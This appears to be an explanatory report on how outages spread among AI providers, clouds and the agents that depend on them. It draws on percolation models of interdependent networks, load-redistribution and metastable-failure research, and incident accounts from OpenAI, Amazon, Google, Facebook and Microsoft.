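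The second row uses the 90-day uptime figures that Notebookcheck collected, which were 99.64 per cent for ChatGPT and 99.4 per cent for Claude's website. Grok's downtime is assumed to be 1 per cent. These percentages probably leave out a lot of disruption. On 4 September, OpenAI's page showed 100 per cent uptime for Codex over the previous 90 days, although OpenAI had listed four Codex components as affected the day before.

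The third row accounts for failures clustering in working hours, when engineers make most changes and traffic is heaviest. If all the failures fall within 40 of the week's 168 hours, each service is degraded 4.2 per cent of the time in those hours, and the triple overlap grows by a factor of 4.2², or about 18. The September failures fell in working hours on the US east coast.

The last row uses figures from IsDown's *AI Systems Status Report January 2026* (2026), which counts every hour in which a provider had an official incident open, however minor. Anthropic had 88.8 such hours in the month (12 per cent of the time) and OpenAI had 44.8 (6 per cent). The report lists no incidents for Grok's maker, so the row again uses an assumed 1 per cent.

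A baseline that runs from 11 months to 300 years can't rule coincidence in or out. But if Memphis explains both the Claude and Grok failures, only OpenAI's has to be a coincidence. OpenAI logged 55 incidents in July and August, and Claude's main incident lasted 2 hours 50 minutes. The chance that at least one OpenAI incident starts in a window of that length is about 10 per cent if incidents fall at random, and about 36 per cent if they all fall in working hours. If we guess that only one incident in ten is big enough to make the news, the chance falls to between 1 and 4 per cent.

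That is small for a single Claude outage, but Claude has many outages. IsDown counted five major Anthropic incidents in January, a pace of 60 a year. If they last about as long as September's, a newsworthy ChatGPT failure would start during a major Claude outage 0.6 to 2.6 times a year by chance alone. Coincidence could therefore explain why ChatGPT was down too, without a hidden shared supplier.

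### The dispute over the outages of November 2026

Between 12 and 17 November 2026, four large US organisations had serious outages. Microsoft's email service was down for nearly a day, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) grounded flights nationwide, customers of the bank Chase couldn't reach their money, and several Apple services stopped working. US Senator Mark Warner blamed organisations for rushing to patch software flaws, which AI tools now find faster than companies can fix. Jay Clayton, the US director of national intelligence, ruled out cyberattacks and also pointed to patching "on much larger scale".

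Mark Giles, research director at Ookla, which owns Downdetector, told Gioino (2026) that he saw "a bit of a coincidence" and nothing that linked the outages. Gioino's article, *‘The whole internet screams at once’*, also reports most of the explanations below. The details on Microsoft come from *Recent spate of outages attributed to technical issues* (Deutscher, 2026).

| Organisation | Date | Stated cause | Sign of a hurried patch? |
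|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 12–13 November | Two bugs in network software, one unnoticed for three months and one a day old | Possible for the newer bug |
| FAA | 13 November | Unstable legacy equipment; a contractor had been installing a router at one of the sites | No, though something had just changed |
| Chase | 16 November | Software bug | Unclear |
| Apple | 17 November | Faulty internal update | Possible, if the update was for security |

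None of these explanations mentions a security patch. At least two of the four involve a recent change, but that is weak support for Warner, since changes also cause many outages in ordinary weeks. The bug at Chase also kept Wells Fargo customers from their money. This is the clearest link between two companies, and it has nothing to do with patching.

Warner's theory doesn't fit the definition of a common-cause failure, because no shared part broke. Hurried patching would be a shared condition that raises each organisation's own failure rate, p in the common-shock model, for weeks or months. Outages would be more frequent throughout that period, but they wouldn't all start in the same minute or follow a particular order. Downdetector's count of large outages in the 30 days before Gioino's article was typical, because October had been quiet. That is evidence against a lasting rise, although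 a rush that began in November would not show up yet.

Downdetector counts an outage as large when one company draws more than 50,000 US reports in a day, and it records slightly more than one a week. If these outages occurred at random, at an average of 1.1 a week, a week with four or more would occur about 1.3 times a year, so the November cluster is not unusual by itself. Weeks with five or more would occur only once every three or four years, yet the previous twelve months had two, one of them at Christmas. Large outages seem to cluster somewhat more than they would by chance, though heavy holiday use could explain the Christmas week as well as patches could.

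To settle the dispute, someone would need to know which change came before each outage, whether it was a security fix, and how long engineers had tested it. They would also need the same facts for the many patches that caused no trouble. Companies disclose their outages one at a time, if at all, and no US agency publishes a running count.

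## Percolation models of networks that depend on each other

Unlike the common-shock model, percolation models represent which parts of a system depend on which others. Percolation theory studies how a network's connected parts shrink or grow as nodes or links are removed or added. Since 2009 physicists have applied it to pairs of networks that depend on each other, such as a power grid and the computers that control it. They found that such a pair can collapse completely after a fault only slightly larger than one it would have survived. Whether agents and their suppliers can collapse this way depends mostly on whether the suppliers also rely on the agents.

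### One network on its own

Take a very large network whose nodes are linked at random, with k links per node on average. A fault stops nodes at random, and a fraction p survive. In percolation models, a surviving node works only if it belongs to the giant component. This rule is rough but reasonable for a power station, since a station cut off with two or three neighbours can't draw on the rest of the grid.

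Let P be the fraction of all nodes that work in the end. To be one of them, a node has to survive the fault, which has probability p, and at least one of its neighbours has to work. On average kP neighbours work. In a random network of this kind the number follows a Poisson distribution, so the chance that no neighbour works is e^(−kP), and

P = p(1 − e^(−kP))

P = 0 always solves this equation. When P is very small, 1 − e^(−kP) is close to kP, so the right-hand side is close to pkP. If pk is below 1, the right-hand side is smaller than P for every positive P, so zero is the only solution. If pk is above 1, a positive solution also exists, and it is tiny when pk is only just above 1. The network therefore collapses at p = 1/k, shrinking to nothing without a jump.

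With four links per node, the network collapses when 25 per cent of the nodes remain. The giant component is already small by then, holding only about 2 per cent of the original nodes when 26 per cent remain.

### Two networks that need each other

Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues (2009), in *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks*, added a second network. Each node in network A has one partner in network B, and neither partner works without the other. The links inside A and the links inside B are random and unrelated. A failure then runs as follows:

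1. A fault stops a fraction 1 − p of A's nodes at random, and their partners in B stop too.
2. In A, every survivor outside the giant component stops, and so does its partner in B.
3. B now has gaps, so some of its survivors are outside B's giant component. They stop, and so do their partners in A.
4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat until a round changes nothing.

For a pair of partners to work at the end, it has to survive the fault, the A node needs a working neighbour in A, and the B node needs a working neighbour in B. If both networks have k links per node, this gives

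P = p(1 − e^(−kP))²

The only change from the single network is the square. For k = 4 the two equations give:

| Nodes left by the fault | Working at the end, one network | Working at the end, coupled pair |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 98% | 96% |
| 80% | 76% | 71% |
| 70% | 65% | 56% |
| 62% | 55% | 37% |
| 61% | 54% | 0 |
| 30% | 9% | 0 |
| 25% | 0 | 0 |

Writing x for kP and rearranging gives pk = x/(1 − e^(−x)) for the single network and pk = x/(1 − e^(−x))² for the pair. In each case, the threshold is the lower limit of the right-hand side, because nothing works at any smaller pk. For the single network that limit is 1, which the expression approaches as x shrinks to zero, so nothing is left working at the threshold. For the pair, the expression becomes infinite as x shrinks to zero, and its minimum is 2.4554, at x = 1.2564. The pair therefore collapses at p = 2.4554/k, with a fraction 1.2564/k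 still working just before. With k = 4, it collapses when about 61 per cent of the nodes remain, and the working share falls from about 31 per cent to zero. Buldyrev and colleagues derived the same values by another method and matched them in simulations.

### Why the collapse is abrupt

The outcome changes abruptly with the size of the fault, but the collapse itself can take many rounds. If k = 4 and the fault leaves 60 per cent of the nodes, that is just too few to prevent collapse. Pruning A, then B, then A again, and so on, as in the steps above, leaves 53, 43, 39, 36, 34, 33, 31, 30, 28, 27, 25, 22, 18, 11 and finally 0 per cent of the nodes working. The losses shrink to about 1.4 points per round by the eighth pruning and then grow again.

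In *Simultaneous first and second order percolation transitions in interdependent networks*, Zhou, Bashan and colleagues (2012) explained this pattern by counting how many failures each failure causes in the next round. Early on, this number is below 1 because both networks are still well connected and losing one node cuts off few others. As the networks thin out, each loss cuts off more nodes. If the number reaches 1 before the failures die out, the cascade can continue at a nearly constant rate for a long time. Once the number passes 1, the rest of the system fails quickly. The slow stretch lasts longer in larger networks, and an operator who watched only the number of working nodes could easily mistake it for the end of the cascade.

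A single network has no such process because it is pruned only once and no damage comes back from a second network. The process also requires the two networks to be wired differently. Gross, Bonamassa and Havlin (2023) point out in *Dynamics of cascades in spatial interdependent networks* that if failures in one layer produce identical failures in the other, there is no feedback and the pair behaves like one network.

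### Partial dependence and several supports

Some nodes can manage without a partner, such as servers with emergency power. Parshani, Buldyrev and Havlin (2010), in *Interdependent networks*, let only a fraction q_A of A's nodes need a partner in B, and a fraction q_B of B's nodes need one in A. If the fault strikes A, the working fractions are

P_A = p(1 − e^(−kP_A))(1 − q_A e^(−kP_B))

P_B = (1 − e^(−kP_B))(1 − q_B + q_B p(1 − e^(−kP_A)))

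The last bracket in each line is the probability that the other network doesn't cause the node to fail. With q_A = q_B = 1, both equations reduce to the earlier one. The table fixes k = 4 and q_B = 1, so every node in B depends on A, and varies q_A, the fraction of nodes in A that depend on B.

| Share of A's nodes that need B | B collapses when A is down to | B's working share just before |
|---|---|---|
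| 0 | 40% | close to zero |
| 21% | 46% | close to zero |
| 50% | 54% | 17% |
| 100% | 61% | 31% |

In random networks, the collapse changes from gradual to abrupt at q_A = 0.208. This means about 79 per cent of A's nodes must be able to work without B for the jump to disappear. Making only half of A's nodes independent shrinks the jump but doesn't remove it. On two square grids, the collapse is abrupt for any coupling above zero, according to *The extreme vulnerability of interdependent spatially embedded networks* (2012).

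Shao, Buldyrev and colleagues (2010), in *Cascade of failures in coupled network systems with multiple support-dependent relations*, gave nodes several possible supports instead. A node has c supports in the other network on average and works as long as one of them does. If the fault leaves a fraction p of each network, and the networks are alike, then

P = p(1 − e^(−cP))(1 − e^(−kP))

With k = 4, the pair collapses when 61 per cent of nodes remain if nodes have four supports on average, and when 42 per cent remain if they have ten. If each node had exactly one partner, the same double fault would bring the pair down at 78 per cent. With unlimited supports, the equation reduces to that of a single network, with a threshold of 25 per cent. But for any finite c the collapse is still abrupt, because the right-hand side of the equation shrinks with the square of P when P is small. Extra supports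 let the pair survive larger faults, but only independence from the other network removes the jump. The calculation assumes that each node's supports are chosen at random, so it doesn't cover supports that all run on one cloud.

Networks can also have links between them that are not dependencies. In *Percolation in Interdependent and Interconnected Networks*, Hu, Ksherim and colleagues (2011) added links through which a group of nodes cut off in one network could reach the giant component of the other. These links made the pair of networks sturdier, but in some cases adding more of them made a gradual collapse abrupt. They also found a mixed case, in which the working share dropped sharply when 66 per cent of the nodes remained, then shrank smoothly to zero at 56 per cent.

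### How well the terms fit agents

To apply the model, let A be the suppliers and B the agents.

| In the model | Among agents and suppliers |
|---|---|
| Partner link | A dependency with no working alternative |
| Link inside a network | Two agents that pass work to each other, or two suppliers that exchange traffic |
| Giant component | The largest group whose members can still reach one another |
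| q_B | Share of agents that can't work without their supplier |
| q_A | Share of suppliers that can't work without the agents |

The assumption that a node must belong to the giant component to function fits agents worst. The refund agent needs its five suppliers, but it doesn't need to reach other retailers' agents to serve the customer. Belonging to a large connected group matters for the internet itself and would matter for agents that trade in a common market, but most business agents today neither carry internet traffic nor trade in such a market.

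In *Cascading failures in interdependent networks with finite functional components*, Di Muro, Buldyrev and colleagues (2016) acknowledged that engineers can't easily verify the giant-component rule, and tried a weaker rule under which a node works if it belongs to any connected group of at least s nodes. With s = 2 and k = 4, a fully coupled pair shrinks gradually and disappears at 25 per cent. With s = 3, it collapses at about 50 per cent, and the working share drops from about 13 per cent to zero. The jump therefore doesn't require a giant component, but every version with a jump still has dependencies in both directions.

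Banerjee, Das and Sen (2017), in *A Survey of Interdependency Models for Critical Infrastructure Networks*, raise two further objections to the model of Buldyrev and colleagues. First, it assumes that each node has exactly one partner in the other network, which is unrealistic. This objection is even stronger for AI agents than for power grids, because one provider serves thousands of organisations. Second, nodes that remain connected may still lack the capacity to serve each other, so the model can overestimate how much survives.

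There is also little evidence from real systems. The 2003 blackout in Italy inspired the original model. Havlin, Araújo and colleagues (2010), in *Catastrophic Cascade of Failures in Interdependent Networks*, show a simulated cascade on the map of the Italian grid, in which one failed power station shuts down four servers, three more lose contact, and the damage eventually covers more than half the system. The simulation illustrates the model's rules and doesn't reconstruct the actual blackout. Researchers can't shut down a country's infrastructure to test the theory, but Gross and colleagues describe a laboratory version with two superconducting layers that exchange heat but no current. Each layer lost its superconductivity gradually when warmed alone, but the two lost it abruptly when coupled. The experiment shows that the feedback occurs in a physical system, but not that it occurs in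 any pair of business networks.

### When the dependency runs one way

Most dependency between agents and suppliers runs in one direction. An agent needs its provider, but the provider can serve other customers if that agent stops. If the suppliers are network A and the agents are network B, then in the terms of Parshani and colleagues, q_B is close to 1 and q_A is close to 0 (the first row of the partial-dependence table). The agents fail sooner than the suppliers, since B disappears when 40 per cent of A is left, while A lasts until 25 per cent is left. But the decline is gradual, because failures in B do not spread back to A.

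The same holds without giant components, provided that the dependencies contain no loops. One can then list the nodes so that each comes after everything it needs, and find which ones stop working in a single pass down the list. Suppose that each cloud and each provider works with probability p, independently. An organisation that needs one provider, which needs one cloud, is served with probability p². If it can use either of two providers on separate clouds, the probability is 1 − (1 − p²)². At p = 0.9, these probabilities are 81 and 96 per cent. Both vary smoothly with p, and adding more organisations doesn't introduce a jump.

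A smooth decline can still be severe. Banerjee and colleagues describe a one-way model of Italy's power grid and research internet, in which an internet node stops when its local power supply falls below 75 per cent of normal. In this model, the failure of a few power lines could disconnect the internet network completely. In the running example of 100 organisations, a failure of cloud X stops 60 of them without any feedback.

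### Replacing the giant component with "all of" and "any of"

A better rule for agents is to list what each one needs. Banerjee and colleagues propose Boolean equations for this purpose, in which a product means "all of" and a plus sign means "any of". The equation

agent ← I·(A + B)

describes an agent that needs the identity service I and at least one of the providers A and B. These equations give necessary conditions only, since the agent can still fail because of its own bugs.

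Replacing each provider with the cloud it rents from reveals indirect dependencies. In the running example, providers A and C rent from cloud X, and B and D rent from Y. An organisation that uses A and keeps B as a backup has A + B, which becomes X + Y, so it can run on either cloud. If the backup is C, A + C becomes X + X, which simplifies to X. The backup then protects against a fault at A itself but not against one at cloud X.

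The table reruns the example with different rules, on the assumption that a backup can carry all the work sent to it.

| Rule | Organisations stopped if X fails | If Y fails |
|---|---|---|
| Each organisation needs its one provider | 60 | 40 |
| A's 40 customers can use A or B | 20 | 40 |
| A's 40 customers can use A or C | 60 | 40 |
| A's 40 customers need both A and B | 60 | 80 |
| Each needs its one provider, and all 100 need an identity service on Y | 60 | 100 |

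The second and fourth rows have the same contracts, but a second provider cuts the damage from X's failure by two-thirds in one and doubles the damage from Y's failure in the other. The effect depends on whether the agent can finish its task with only one provider or sends part of every task to each. Ramp's payment data would look the same in both cases.

The last row changes the ranking of the clouds. A failure of Y would stop everyone because they all need the login system it hosts, even though Y carries the smaller providers and would rank as the safer of the two by number of model customers. A company can overlook this kind of dependency when it buys a backup model, because the login system isn't part of the model contract.

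Some rules fall between requiring all of a node's supports and requiring any one of them. *Robustness on distributed coupling networks with multiple dependent links* (2023) requires each node to have at least M working supports, which could describe an agent that accepts an answer only when two of three models agree. *Data-Calibrated Climate Outage Stress Testing for Joint Power-Communication Networks* (2026) uses three states (failed, degraded and fully working) instead of just working and stopped. Its scenarios draw on recorded outages, but its network is a standard test grid. A cascade model of agents needs the degraded state because an AI model can be slow or inaccurate without stopping completely.

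### Where loops do exist

When Boolean rules form loops, they can produce the same back-and-forth collapse as the percolation model. Banerjee and colleagues give an example with four power nodes and three communication nodes. The first power node fails and stops a communication node that needed it. That stops a second power node, which stops the other two communication nodes, and then the last two power nodes fail. The first failure thus brings down the other six nodes, although several of them had alternatives.

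Loops also make recovery harder. If a service and a tool need each other, the equations service ← tool and tool ← service have two solutions, one where both work and one where both are down. Once both are down, repairing the original fault isn't enough, and someone has to restart one of them without relying on the other. Without loops, everything can work again as soon as the original fault is gone.

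The best-documented loops involve repair tools. In October 2021 a maintenance command at Facebook accidentally disconnected the network that joins its data centres. A bug in the tool that checks such commands let it through. Facebook (2021) reported that its DNS servers still worked, but when they lost contact with the data centres they automatically withdrew the routes that the rest of the internet used to reach them. This part of the failure resembles percolation, since working machines became useless when they lost their connection to the rest.

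The engineers then couldn't use their usual remote access because the data centres' networks were down. The backup access was down too, and the loss of DNS had broken many of their diagnostic tools. They had to travel to the data centres, where security measures slowed the engineers down. Facebook judged that the extra security was worth a slower recovery from a rare event.

OpenAI's outage of 11 December 2024 shows how long such a loop can delay recovery. According to OpenAI's *API, ChatGPT & Sora Facing Issues* (2024), a new monitoring service overwhelmed the control plane, the software that administers its clusters of servers. The services that answer users were supposed to run without the control plane, but they needed it to find one another. Engineers identified the cause at 3:16 pm, the same minute customers first felt the effects, but they needed the overwhelmed control plane to remove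 the monitoring service. The first cluster recovered at 4:36 pm and the last at 7:38 pm, more than four hours after the diagnosis.

Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on the recent OpenAI public incident write-up* (2024) compares the two incidents as failures that also broke the operators' own tools. Neither service needed the loop to run normally. Facebook's users, for example, didn't need its diagnostic tools until something broke. A map of what each service needs to run would therefore miss these loops unless it also included what engineers need to restart the service. Unlike the collapse in percolation models, the loops made the outages longer rather than wider, though a tenfold increase in duration loses as many hours of work as a tenfold increase in reach.

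A smaller loop slowed one region's recovery from an OpenAI outage in February 2026. A faulty configuration change broke logins, and users' programs kept retrying. OpenAI found that the retries hampered the system that distributes configuration, which also had to deliver the correction. Most regions recovered by 1:03 pm, but this region took until 3:05 pm.

Companies can break repair loops by keeping a way to access their systems that doesn't depend on the service. After the 2024 outage, OpenAI planned to set up emergency access to the control plane and make the services that run beneath it more independent. GitHub, which hosts its own source code on github.com, keeps a mirror so its engineers can reach the code when the site is down.

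Engineers have begun to use AI models as repair tools. Anthropic's *Claude on call* describes Claude as the first responder when the company's software builds and deployments fail, with its own account and access to monitoring systems. Alex Palcuie, a reliability engineer at Anthropic, also uses Claude during incidents, and his biography for the talk *Can Claude Fix Itself?* mentions fixing Claude without Claude when it goes down. Repair currently follows an "any of" rule, because engineers can still investigate without the model, though more slowly. It would become an "all of" rule if they lost the skill or access to do so, and Palcuie lists the erosion of human expertise among the things engineering leaders have to avoid.

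All of these loops lie inside one company. A loop between companies would exist if a cloud provider's engineers couldn't restore its cloud without a model that runs on it. Amazon, Google and Microsoft both supply Anthropic and buy from it, so such a loop is possible, but buying from Anthropic doesn't mean that they need Claude for repairs. Each provider could check by running a recovery drill with Claude switched off.

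## Overload when work moves to the surviving services

The Boolean rules for backups assume that a backup can handle all the work it receives. If it can't, it may fail too. When a component fails, its work moves to the surviving components, a process called load redistribution. Whether the failure spreads to them depends on how much work moves and how much spare capacity they have.

### How much the survivors can carry

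The simplest model is proportional sharing. Total normal work is set to 1, and every supplier's capacity is (1 + α) times its normal load, where α is the headroom. When a share f of the work loses its supplier, a fraction m of that share moves to the surviving suppliers, and each takes on extra work in proportion to its size.

1. Before the failure, the survivors carry 1 − f.
2. The work that moves is mf, so they now have to carry 1 − f + mf.
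3. Their combined capacity is (1 + α)(1 − f).
4. They hold as long as 1 − f + mf ≤ (1 + α)(1 − f). Subtracting 1 − f from both sides leaves mf ≤ α(1 − f), or

m ≤ α(1 − f)/f

If all the work moves, m is 1 and the condition becomes f ≤ α/(1 + α). Any larger loss overloads the survivors.

With headroom of 25 per cent, the limit on f is 0.25/1.25, or 20 per cent of the work. In the running example of 100 organisations, this gives:

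| What fails | Work that loses its supplier | Most of it that can safely move | Headroom needed for all of it to move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider D | 10% | all | 11% |
| Provider C | 20% | all, with nothing to spare | 25% |
| Provider B | 30% | 58% | 43% |
| Provider A, or cloud Y | 40% | 37.5% | 67% |
| Cloud X | 60% | 17% | 150% |

Losing provider A is therefore safe only if at most 37.5 per cent of its work moves to the surviving services. The rest has to wait until A is back.

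The 25 per cent headroom is an assumption, since AI providers don't publish theirs. The true figure at busy times could be much lower, because idle AI chips are expensive and Anthropic was rationing customers' usage in spring 2026 for lack of capacity. With 5 per cent headroom, only 7.5 per cent of A's work could move. Headroom also varies with the time of day. If traffic falls by half at night, a provider with 25 per cent to spare at its daily peak has spare capacity equal to 150 per cent of its night-time load, enough to absorb the loss of A completely.

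The threshold is also optimistic because services slow down well before they reach full capacity. In the simplest queueing model, with one server and random arrivals, the average response takes 1/(1 − u) times as long as the work itself, where u is the share of capacity in use. With headroom of 25 per cent, u is normally 0.8 and the response takes 5 times as long as the work. This rises to 10 times at u = 0.9 and 25 times at u = 0.96. If customers can tolerate at most a doubling of the normal response time, u can't exceed 0.9, and only about 19 per cent of A's work can move, half of what the threshold allows.

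### Forty sensible backups

Proportional sharing spreads the displaced work as widely as possible, but customers who choose their own backups may concentrate it on one provider. Suppose all 40 of A's customers pick B, the next largest provider. B normally serves 30 organisations and has capacity for 37.5. It can take seven of A's customers, but the eighth overloads it.

Each customer's choice is reasonable, because B runs on a different cloud and one more organisation adds about 3 per cent to its load. But the customers all need B in the same hour, and none of them knows how many others have made the same plan. B's operator can't easily find out either, because a backup account looks like any other account with little traffic.

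| What happens when A fails | Organisations' worth of work still done |
|---|---|
| Nobody has a backup | 60 |
| All 40 move to B, and B collapses | 30 |
| All 40 move to B, B collapses, and its 70 customers move to C and D | 0 |
| All 40 move to B, which turns away what it can't handle | 67.5 |
| All 40 spread across B, C and D, which turn away what they can't handle | 75 |

In the second row, the backups increase the loss from 40 organisations to 70 because B fails completely when overloaded. In the fourth, the same contracts reduce the loss because B keeps running at full capacity and refuses the excess work. Whether backups are worth having therefore depends partly on how the backup provider handles overload, which its customers rarely get to test.

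### Overload that spreads in steps

In proportional sharing, every survivor reaches its limit at the same moment. Two older models let overload spread from one component to the next.

Motter and Lai (2002), in *Cascade-based attacks on complex networks*, studied networks that carry traffic, such as power grids and the internet. In their model, every pair of nodes exchanges one unit along the shortest path, and a node's load is the number of shortest paths that pass through it. Its capacity is (1 + α) times its initial load. When a node fails, traffic moves to new shortest paths, which can push other nodes over their capacity. Those nodes then fail too, and the process repeats until no remaining node is overloaded.

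They found that losing one node at random usually did little damage. But in networks where a few nodes carried most of the traffic, losing a single heavily loaded node could break up a large part of the network. Networks with evenly spread loads were much sturdier.

The capacity rule explains part of this result. A detour that normally carries little traffic gets little spare capacity, because spare capacity is α times the usual load. The same applies to a small backup provider. With 25 per cent headroom, D can take on the work of 2.5 extra organisations, however many have named it in their emergency plans. The routing rule fits agents less well, because an agent's requests go wherever its owner has a contract and working credentials, not along the shortest path in a graph.

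The CASCADE model of Dobson, Carreras and Newman (2005), in *A loading-dependent model of probabilistic cascading failure*, has no map at all. It works like this:

1. There are n identical components, each with a random load spread evenly between 0 and 1. A component fails if its load exceeds 1.
2. A disturbance adds a small load d to every component, and those near their limit fail.
3. Each failure adds a load p to every other component, which may cause more failures.
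4. The process stops when a round brings no new failures.

Since loads are spread evenly, an extra load p pushes a fraction p of the components over the limit. Each failure therefore directly causes about np further failures on average, at least early on. This average is the propagation rate, λ. If λ is below 1, one initial failure leads on average to 1/(1 − λ) failures in a very large system, which is 2 when λ is 0.5 and 10 when λ is 0.9. With only 100 components, the exact averages are 1.96 and 6.7. Near λ = 1, cascade sizes vary widely, with many small cascades and a few that take down almost everything. If λ is above 1, the whole system has a substantial chance of failing.

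When work moves between servers, λ depends on how much work moves and how much spare capacity the servers have. Suppose each server handles 100 requests a second, and the servers' spare capacities are spread evenly between 0 and w. If one fails and its work is divided equally among n others, each receives 100/n more. The chance that this exceeds a given server's spare capacity is 100/(nw), so λ, the expected number of new failures, is 100/w. With w = 200, λ is 0.5 and the cascade dies out. With w = 50, λ is 2. If only a fraction m of the work moves, λ is 100m/w.

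CASCADE was built for power grids and assumes uniform loads for convenience. It also fixes p, the load that each failure adds to every surviving component, but as a group of servers shrinks, each failure adds more load to every survivor than the previous failure did. Estimating λ for AI services would require records of which failures followed which.

### Retries, and overload that outlasts its trigger

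Retries add to the total amount of work, which has so far stayed the same. The extra work does little harm when a fault is brief and affects few requests, but it can prolong an overload.

Suppose requests wait in line, and during an overload the wait exceeds the callers' time limit. The service still does the work, but every answer arrives too late to count. If each program makes up to r extra attempts, demand rises to 1 + r times normal. Capacity is only 1 + α times normal. The overload therefore sustains itself whenever

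r > α

A service with 25 per cent headroom is overloaded if every request is retried even once. With two retries per request, demand is three times normal, and engineers have to cut new requests below 42 per cent of the usual number (1.25/3) before the service can catch up. The same service could handle the usual number if it started from an empty queue.

*Metastable Failures in Distributed Systems* (Bronson, Aghayev and colleagues, 2021) named this pattern metastable failure. It begins with a trigger, such as a short network fault or a burst of traffic, and persists after the trigger has gone because a feedback loop keeps the system overloaded. The paper calls a system vulnerable if it runs normally but a large enough trigger could cause a metastable failure. Many services are vulnerable all the time, because avoiding it means paying for machines that are idle on ordinary days.

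In the example with forty backups, B could thus stay overloaded after A recovers. Suppose A recovers after ten minutes and all its customers go back. B's own 30 organisations, making three attempts per request, still send as many requests as 90 organisations normally would, and B has capacity for only 37.5. A status page would show A as healthy and B as down, but not why B was down.

For *Metastable Failures in the Wild* (2022), Huang, Magnusson and colleagues searched public incident reports and found 22 such failures at 11 organisations. They judged that at least 4 of 15 major outages at Amazon's cloud over a decade were of this kind. Retries helped sustain more than half of the failures they studied. The researchers also distinguished two kinds of feedback. Overload can add work, for example through retries, or reduce the capacity to do it, for example when a cache empties and every request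 takes longer. Companies mostly publish reports on severe outages, so the sample is weak evidence of how often a service enters this state and recovers without a public report.

Amazon's cloud outage in October 2025 fits the pattern. The database's addresses were restored by 2:25 am Pacific time, but the system that manages the servers behind customers' virtual machines did not recover with them. It had to renew so many leases (temporary claims on servers) that renewals timed out before they finished and went back into the queue. Amazon called this "congestive collapse". Engineers had to restrict incoming work and restart machines, and the system recovered at 5:28 am, three hours after the database.

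Google's cloud outage of 12 June 2025 had a similar delay. A faulty policy record crashed the software that checks whether requests are allowed. When copies of that software restarted in the largest regions, they all read from the same database at once and overloaded it. Google reported that the copies lacked randomised backoff, which makes each program wait a random and increasing time before it tries again. Recovery in the Iowa region took up to 2 hours and 40 minutes.

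### How agents change demand

A person who gets an error from a chatbot may give up after two tries, but an agent may keep retrying for as long as its program allows. The official Python libraries of both OpenAI and Anthropic retry many kinds of failed request twice by default, with a growing pause between attempts. These defaults are sensible for one layer, but agents often have several layers that retry. If the library, the gateway and the agent's own program each make up to three attempts, one step can produce 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 requests.

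Long tasks add another multiplier if an agent that hits an error starts again from the beginning. Let s be the chance that a call succeeds and n the number of calls in a task. An agent that repeats only the failed call needs n/s calls on average. One that restarts the whole task needs (s⁻ⁿ − 1)/(1 − s). For a task of twenty calls:

| Calls that fail | Calls per task if the agent repeats the failed call | Calls per task if it starts again |
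|---|---|---|
| 1% | 20 | 22 |
| 10% | 22 | 72 |
| 20% | 25 | 429 |

Restarting a task after an error adds little demand when errors are rare, so a developer could easily miss the effect in testing. At a 20 per cent error rate, restarting multiplies demand by more than twenty, assuming that the agent never gives up and that failures are independent. Agents that save their progress avoid most of this extra demand.

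An agent can also respond to an error in ways that a retry limit doesn't count. It may rephrase the request, look for another tool with the same function, or start a second agent to investigate. Each response creates new requests that the service can't identify as repeats.

There is good evidence that automatic retries have harmed the services agents depend on, as in OpenAI's outage of February 2026. But the accounts from OpenAI, Amazon and Google don't separate agents' retries from those of ordinary software, so we can't tell from them whether agents make overload worse than other software does. A provider could measure this from its own logs by comparing how far requests per completed task rise above normal during an outage for agents and for people in a chat window.

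### Refusing work to stay up

Engineers can keep an overloaded service running in several ways, all of which involve refusing some work. The harm depends on whose work is refused and what the caller does next.

A rate limit caps how many requests each customer can send in a given time. In effect it sets m. If B limits each of A's 40 customers to just under a fifth of their normal work, their combined work fits within B's spare capacity. B's regular customers are unaffected, but the newcomers' agents run at about a fifth of their usual speed. A fixed limit also blocks requests on days when machines are idle. Providers commonly give higher limits to accounts that spend more, so a company's emergency account may have a low limit. A company that has tested its backup with a single request won't discover this until it moves all its traffic.

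Load shedding drops requests when the service itself is close to its limit, regardless of who sent them. It adapts to the service's actual capacity, but refusing requests also takes work, because the server must receive each one and return an error. Suppose refusing a request takes a tenth of the effort of serving it. When demand is three times what the service can handle, it still serves 78 per cent of its normal maximum. At ten times, refusals use all its capacity.

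For agents, it also matters which requests the service drops. If it drops 20 per cent at random and agents don't retry, only 1.2 per cent of twenty-call tasks finish (0.8²⁰). If it refuses 20 per cent of new tasks and lets the others continue, 80 per cent finish. The provider can do this only if each request carries a label identifying its task. Refusing new tasks also leaves fewer tasks, such as refunds, half-finished.

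A circuit breaker in the calling program opens after a certain number of errors, which stops calls to the service for a while. The program then sends a few test requests and resumes if they succeed. This relieves the service and saves the caller from waiting. But a breaker may cut off a service that is failing only for some requests. Many breakers with the same settings can also open and close together, which turns a steady overload into a series of surges. And if the program switches to a backup when the breaker opens, the load it takes off the original service moves to the backup.

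Retry budgets limit the multiplication. If a program may send one retry for every ten original requests, retries can raise demand by at most 10 per cent, which is within the assumed headroom. However, some requests will fail that a second attempt would have saved.

Recovery needs the same restraint, which makes customers wait longer but lowers the risk of a second collapse. According to Boston University's *RESOLVED* (2025), Microsoft took this approach on 29 October 2025 when it repaired Azure Front Door, the service that directs web traffic to its cloud. It reloaded settings and rebalanced traffic gradually to avoid overloading the system as dependent services returned.

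### Microsoft 365, 12 and 13 November 2026

A year later, a much larger overload caused Microsoft's nearly day-long email outage. According to a staff memo reported in Just the News' *Microsoft declares 'code red' to address weaknesses in engineering*, it affected customers more than any other event in the history of Exchange Online, the email part of Microsoft 365. Because the work moved between Microsoft's own servers rather than between companies, there is an unusually detailed account of where it went.

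In its final report of 20 November, Microsoft (2026) attributes the failure to a latent Windows defect in the network gateway servers that connect users to their mailboxes. The defect was specific to a configuration that Exchange Online used. Three conditions together exposed it: planned maintenance had reduced capacity, Teams traffic had shifted to the Exchange gateways, and North American traffic was at its peak. EconoTimes' *Microsoft Says More Than 80% of Gateway Servers Went Unresponsive* (2026) summarises the preliminary report of 15 November, which gives further details.

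| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| July | Microsoft starts to deploy a gateway fix that contains the defect |
| 12 November, 01:07 | Teams traffic moves to the gateway that Exchange Online uses |
| 12 November, 16:20 | Exchange Online starts to fail for most users |
| 12 November, about 16:40 | Microsoft sends its first notice to customers |
| 13 November, 16:10 | Impact ends |
| 14 November, 04:15 | Microsoft declares the incident resolved |

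The start and end times match those in 365Fanatic's *Microsoft 365 outage 12 November 2026* (2026), a summary of the final report. Slashdot's *Microsoft Admits Some Emails Bounced During Global Outlook Outage, Reveals New Failures* (2026) is the source for the delay of about 20 minutes before the first notice.

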